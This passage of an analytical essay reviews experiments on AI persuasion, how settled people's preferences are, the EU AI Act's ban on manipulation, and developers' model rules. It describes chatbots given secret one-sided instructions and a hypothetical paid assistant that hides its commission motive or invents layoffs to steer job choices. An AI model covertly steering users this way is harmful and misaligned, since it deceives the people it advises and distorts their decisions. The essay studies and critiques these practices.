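An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine. A hidden aim can therefore have a noticeable effect when the conversation is already about the subject it concerns. This is usually the case when an assistant gives advice, because the user raises the subject.

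Other comparisons more clearly separate how large an effect is from how manipulative it is. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down and shortened its messages, its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10. It was still trying to persuade people with the same kind of strategy, so none of the three standards gives a reason to call the slower version less manipulative. Conversely, Sabour and colleagues gave one assistant a list of manipulative tactics and found that it steered no more choices than the assistant with only a hidden incentive.

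A company therefore can't defend a hidden influence by showing that few people changed their minds. A large change of opinion doesn't establish manipulation either, since people ought to respond strongly to good evidence they hadn't heard before. The size and duration of the effect matter for how much harm an influence does. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

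### Forming a view and changing one

All these experiments record a shift in people's answers, but a shift can mean either that people changed their minds or that they constructed a view where they had none.

The topics of the experiments give some indication of whether participants already had preferences. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because they thought many Americans would not have firm views on it. Akbulut and colleagues invented their funds and supplements, so nobody could already have preferred one to another, although people may have had settled attitudes to risk. By contrast, many people have held the same view of the death penalty for years.

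AI systems may have less effect on settled views. In American experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues, conversations with chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. The website Brewminate reports that the shift was roughly 10 to 14 points on legalising psychedelic drugs, a less familiar question for most people. These attempts at persuasion were fairly open, since the researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

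But the pattern did not hold in Canada and Poland, where similar chatbots moved ratings of candidates by about ten points, even though voters in a national election usually know something about the candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* also reports that the opinions of strong partisans in the United States shifted. The subject of a conversation is therefore a poor guide to how settled each person's view was.

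Several of the studies measured something related to this:

- Velez and colleagues recorded how far each person's initial view was from the midpoint of the scale. The effect of covert advocacy did not vary with this distance. The open conversation may have had less effect on people further from the midpoint, but that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data.
- Hackenburg and colleagues asked how much people knew about the issue. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones, which tells us about the lead and not about how settled anyone's view was.
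- Sabour and colleagues asked how confident people were in their first ratings and how familiar they were with the situation. Neither answer predicted whether their choices got better or worse.
- Akbulut and colleagues separated people who began on the opposite side from the model's goal from everyone else. People who started at exactly 50 out of 100 went into the same group as those who already leaned the model's way, so the analysis combines forming a view with strengthening one.

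None of these measures shows whether a person would have given the same answer to a differently worded question before the AI became involved. Someone can give an extreme answer on a subject she has never considered, and a rating near the middle may express a careful judgement that the arguments are balanced. Confidence is a closer measure, but people in the choice blindness experiments were confident about choices they hadn't made.

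The same problem affects a result from Hackenburg and colleagues. Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it. Some of these apparent changes of mind may have reversed opinions that people had formed only a few minutes earlier, when they first answered the survey.

### Measuring how settled a preference was

A better measurement would ask about the same policy repeatedly and in different frames. For example, one wording could describe a basic income by what people would receive, and another by what taxpayers would pay. Suppose two people answer each version three times over several weeks, on a scale from 0 to 100:

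| | What people would receive | What taxpayers would pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 70, 72, 69 | 68, 71, 70 | 70 |
| Carl | 85, 80, 90 | 50, 55, 60 | 70 |

Nadia and Carl have the same average and are equally far from the midpoint. But her answers hardly depend on the wording, while his are about 30 points higher when the question mentions what people would receive. If he were answering carelessly, his answers would vary widely within each column, so this steady gap suggests that he forms his view partly from how the question is framed.

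Suppose Nadia and Carl then talk to an AI that argues against a basic income, and weeks later both answer 55 to either wording. An ordinary experiment would record a fall of 15 points for each. Nadia's new rating is lower than any she gave before, so the AI changed her mind. Carl has settled on a rating he had already given under one of the wordings, so he seems to have constructed a stable preference where he had none.

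An experiment based on this idea could have four steps:

1. Ask people about the issue several times in both wordings, changing the order at random.
2. Group them by how much their answers depend on the wording, and not by how far they are from the midpoint.
3. Within each group, randomly assign people to an AI that argues for the policy, one that argues against it, or one that discusses something else.
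4. Ask again in both wordings some weeks later, without the AI.

Having AIs argue opposite sides to different people would help show whether people like Carl are forming a view. If they are, the two groups should end up with stable views on opposite sides. If their answers still depend on how the question is worded, the conversation probably acted only as another frame.

An AI might also unsettle a view without replacing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days. There was no evidence that the AI succeeded when it tried to strengthen their views. If an AI unsettled the view of someone like Nadia in the proposed experiment, she would start to give different answers to the two wordings.

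Repeated questions might settle people's views on their own. Carl could become consistent just by noticing that he had contradicted himself. Researchers could measure how often this happens in the group that discusses something else. They could also question some people only after the conversation, to check whether asking questions beforehand changes the AI's effect.

Velez and colleagues already have some of the data needed, because they collected several ratings of basic income from their users before the covert advocacy began. They could check whether people whose ratings varied more from week to week also shifted more after it began. To find out whether those people were like Carl, the researchers would also need to ask the question in a second wording.

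The measurement would also show how many people a definition based on true preferences would protect. Such a definition would cover Nadia but not Carl, and most people may be like Carl on the questions they ask an AI.

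## What lawmakers and AI developers prohibit

A rule against manipulation has to work both for people like Nadia and for people like Carl, whose answers depend on how a question is worded. The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Applying the ban means comparing a person's decision with a baseline, the decision she would otherwise have made, though the ban doesn't mention true preferences. AI developers have also written rules for their own models, and most of these concern how a model influences people.

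### The European prohibition

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that people "would not have otherwise taken".
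4. The distorted behaviour causes somebody significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies only to systems that meet all four conditions. The highest fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. Its guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

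The second condition resembles a process account. The Commission considers techniques manipulative if they are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or other vulnerabilities. Nobody has to intend this, since a system might pick up such techniques from its training data or learn them because the people who rate its answers approve of them. The recruitment assistant that keeps whichever opening brings in the most acceptances could therefore meet this condition. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation by a system whose provider has taken suitable precautions.

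*Recital 29*, one of the Act's explanatory passages, also includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. Relentless open nagging might qualify, although it isn't manipulation on the hidden influence account.

### What the person would otherwise have decided

The third condition compares a decision with an alternative that the Act doesn't specify. In different passages of the guidelines, the Commission compares it with what the person would have done:

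- without any contact with the AI system or its deceptive content
- without the manipulative technique
- if she had been fully aware of the influences on her

These baselines can give different results. In the earlier example, 560 out of 1,000 undecided users took the better-paid job after the assistant asked how much pay they would give up for free time, compared with 480 when users saw a table comparing the jobs. These figures and those below are invented.

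| Baseline | Users who take the better-paid job | Effect of the question about pay |
|---|---|---|
| Users read the employers' advertisements and have no assistant | 590 | 30 fewer |
| The assistant shows the comparison table instead | 480 | 80 more |
| The assistant asks about pay after explaining how the question affects people | 530 | 30 more |

The question seems to steer users away from the job that earns the commission if the baseline is having no assistant, but it steers them towards that job if the baseline is the table. Even removing the technique leaves more than one possible baseline, because the assistant has to say something else instead. If it asked users to choose directly, perhaps only 400 would take the better-paid job, and the effect of the question would double from 80 users to 160.

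Under the Act, the changed decision has to result from an impaired ability to make an informed decision, so the natural comparison is with what the same person would decide without that impairment. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's own behaviour. This comparison is close to the third baseline, and it also resembles preference purification because it replaces the actual chooser with a better informed one.

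But the Act requires only that the person would have decided differently, whereas purification also requires that she truly preferred the other decision. An undecided user can take a job she would not otherwise have taken, so the Act can still cover her even if she constructed her preference in the moment. The Act's condition is very easy to meet, though, since even the unpaid assistant's question changes the decision. The other parts of the ban therefore have to separate manipulation from ordinary conversation.

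Following EU consumer law, the Commission tells authorities to consider whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it affects. They don't need to show that it changed a particular person's decision. The average member is reasonably well informed and observant, but the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases may still impair her decisions. An average is a poor guide when a system adapts to each user, like the models that manipulated only the 2 percent of simulated users who were vulnerable. In such cases the Commission allows authorities to examine the effect on specific individuals instead.

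### Distorted preferences as well as distorted behaviour

While the Act was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that it covered only distorted behaviour. They proposed an express ban on AI systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences. They argued that preferences and behaviour affect each other, and that once a system learns what people like, it will treat them differently, which changes what they like. A system could also distort a preference long before the person acts on it.

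An assistant might spend a year encouraging a user to think of free time as laziness, while she has no job offers and makes no decision. Two years later, she might turn down a four-day week that she would once have welcomed. The final Act still refers to behaviour, so an authority would have to connect that refusal to conversations from years before. The proposed rule would apply as soon as the assistant had distorted her preference. The Commission's guidelines move slightly towards the proposed rule by counting interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a kind of impairment.

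This rule is hard to apply if preferences are constructed in the moment. If the user had never thought about how much free time mattered to her, it is unclear what the assistant distorted. Decisions are easier to assess because an authority can at least observe what people do after different messages.

Franklin and colleagues could reply that a distorted preference is one that a manipulative technique has produced. They identify such techniques by a system's incentives, its intent and how covertly it acts, none of which depends on a true preference. However, their definition of an informed decision requires full comprehension, accurate and sufficient information, an understanding of the AI system's influence, and the absence of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. This is circular if manipulation is defined as whatever impairs informed decisions. Lawmakers could avoid the circularity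 by leaving out the last requirement, because the other three describe what the person knows and can be checked separately.

### How the harm requirement narrows the ban

The Commission accepts that some manipulative systems are legal. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. The ban doesn't cover this chatbot, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. A rule based only on autonomy would treat the chatbot much more severely if its users had not agreed to the method.

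Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission would consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, whether they are especially vulnerable, and whether smaller harms add up over time. These criteria work well for a chatbot that encourages self-harm or sells fraudulent products, but they are harder to apply to choices between two good options. The user who takes the better-paid job gains $15,000 a year and loses her free Fridays. If perfect deliberation could have led her to either job, she is not clearly worse off, so the lack of a true preference is again a problem, this time for the last of the four conditions.

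Financial losses avoid this problem but may be too small. The assistant that led a household to the wrong energy supplier cost it $108 a year. A large number of affected households would count towards significance, but the Commission says the effect on each individual must also be material and significant. EU consumer law fits this assistant better because it has no threshold of significant harm, and the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision.

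### Amendment and enforcement

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which left the ban on manipulation in place. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the reasons for extending Article 5 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

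Nobody yet knows how courts will read the phrase "would not have otherwise taken". Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that none had announced action a year after the prohibitions first applied. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported that the first test of the EU's AI rules concerned incidents at AI laboratories.

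The Commission also lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk of AI models, alongside cyberattacks and loss of control (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Companies must document certain information about their models, and the Commission can interview their staff during an investigation. These documents and interviews could give authorities the evidence of a system's aims that process accounts of manipulation require.

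### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Sunstein's proposal for a legal right against manipulation depends less on a general test. He doubts that any single definition will cover every case, and offers two quite different accounts that aim to capture an important set of cases. An approximate definition is enough for a law that begins with particular practices, but a ban on everything people call manipulation would be vague and would probably cover a good deal of ordinary family life.

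Two of his test cases show the advantage of this approach. In one, a hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. In the other, a father who wants his adult child to visit says that he spent years raising the child and may not live much longer. Lawmakers can require hotels to state the full price without deciding whether the father is manipulative. They also don't need to know whether a guest truly prefers this hotel to the one next door, since she would rather pay less for the same room.

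Sunstein writes that liars and deceivers are often like thieves, because they take people's money, time or votes without consent. The comparison fits the hotel well but the paid assistant less well, because the assistant's user keeps her salary and the employer pays the commission.

Companies can read a list of forbidden practices and know what to avoid, but an AI system that tries thousands of messages and keeps the most effective may settle on one that the list doesn't cover. For example, it might remark that ambitious people rarely regret a higher salary, which no legislator would have thought to prohibit. A list therefore needs a more general rule behind it, at least for systems that people consult for advice.

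### What developers tell their models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats being "non-manipulative" as part of honesty. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape the models' character, the main standard is legitimate means of influence. Claude may use evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Disclosure has a supporting role, since Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable revealing how it is influencing someone. Anthropic uses reflective endorsement for the related problem of dependence, asking whether users who come to depend on Claude would approve of this on reflection. Anthropic says it holds Claude to a high standard of honesty because people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as these systems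 become more capable and influential, a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

Like a process account, this rule protects undecided users. Its weak point is that "psychological weakness" can be read too broadly. If every question that draws attention to money counted as exploiting a weakness, Claude could hardly ask about pay. The rule is easier to apply if exploiting a tendency means choosing a question because of that tendency. Claude could then ask about pay to help the user think, but not because the question tends to produce the answer somebody is paying for.

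OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. The first instruction relies on the user's goals, so it gives little guidance when those goals don't favor either of two jobs. The second still applies, because a model can have an agenda whether or not the user has a preference.

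Google DeepMind treats manipulation mainly as a danger of very capable models. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out when a model's abilities require extra precautions. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. This threshold is based on harm, as is the fourth condition of the EU ban, but it requires far greater harm. It could apply to a model capable of swinging an election, but a recruitment assistant that steers a few thousand people towards one employer would fall well below it.

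### The job offers under two of the rules

The EU ban and OpenAI's instruction against steering with an agenda differ most over the paid assistant. The table uses OpenAI's default rules, on the assumption that the assistant's developer hasn't changed them.

| What the assistant does | EU Article 5(1)(a) | OpenAI's rule against steering with an agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, asks about pay to help her think | Allowed | Allowed |
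| Paid, asks about pay and hides why | Allowed unless significant harm is likely | Forbidden |
| Paid, explains the commission and the question's effect, then asks it | Probably allowed as lawful persuasion | Forbidden if the question is still meant to steer her |
| Invents layoffs at the better-paid firm | Forbidden if significant harm is likely | Forbidden if the lie serves an agenda |

Under the EU ban, the paid assistant that hides its motive may well be using a manipulative technique. It exploits a known bias, and the user doesn't understand how the question could affect her, which the Commission considers part of an informed decision. But she ends up with a good job at a higher salary, so significant harm would be hard to establish. The invented layoffs are a stronger case, because they cost her $15,000 a year. But the company could argue that the free Fridays she got in return are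 worth as much.

Disclosure changes the result more under the EU ban than under OpenAI's rule, because an assistant that admits to an agenda still has one. The Commission describes persuasion as transparent influence, in which the system's objectives are explained and people can evaluate the information for themselves. It accepts subliminal techniques in a language-learning program if users freely consent after learning how the program works, which in effect respects their preferences about how their preferences change. The candid assistant would probably benefit from this reasoning, although most people who are told about a default still keep it.

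OpenAI's rule against steering has a different gap, because developers may be able to override it. OpenAI's models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product with the model, then those of the user. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines in the Model Spec, within limits that OpenAI sets. Suppose the recruitment company instructs the model to present the better-paid job favourably. The model is now serving the company's agenda, and the user can't see the instruction. If developers can override the rule, it doesn't protect her from a company using the model to earn a commission, only from a model with its own aims.
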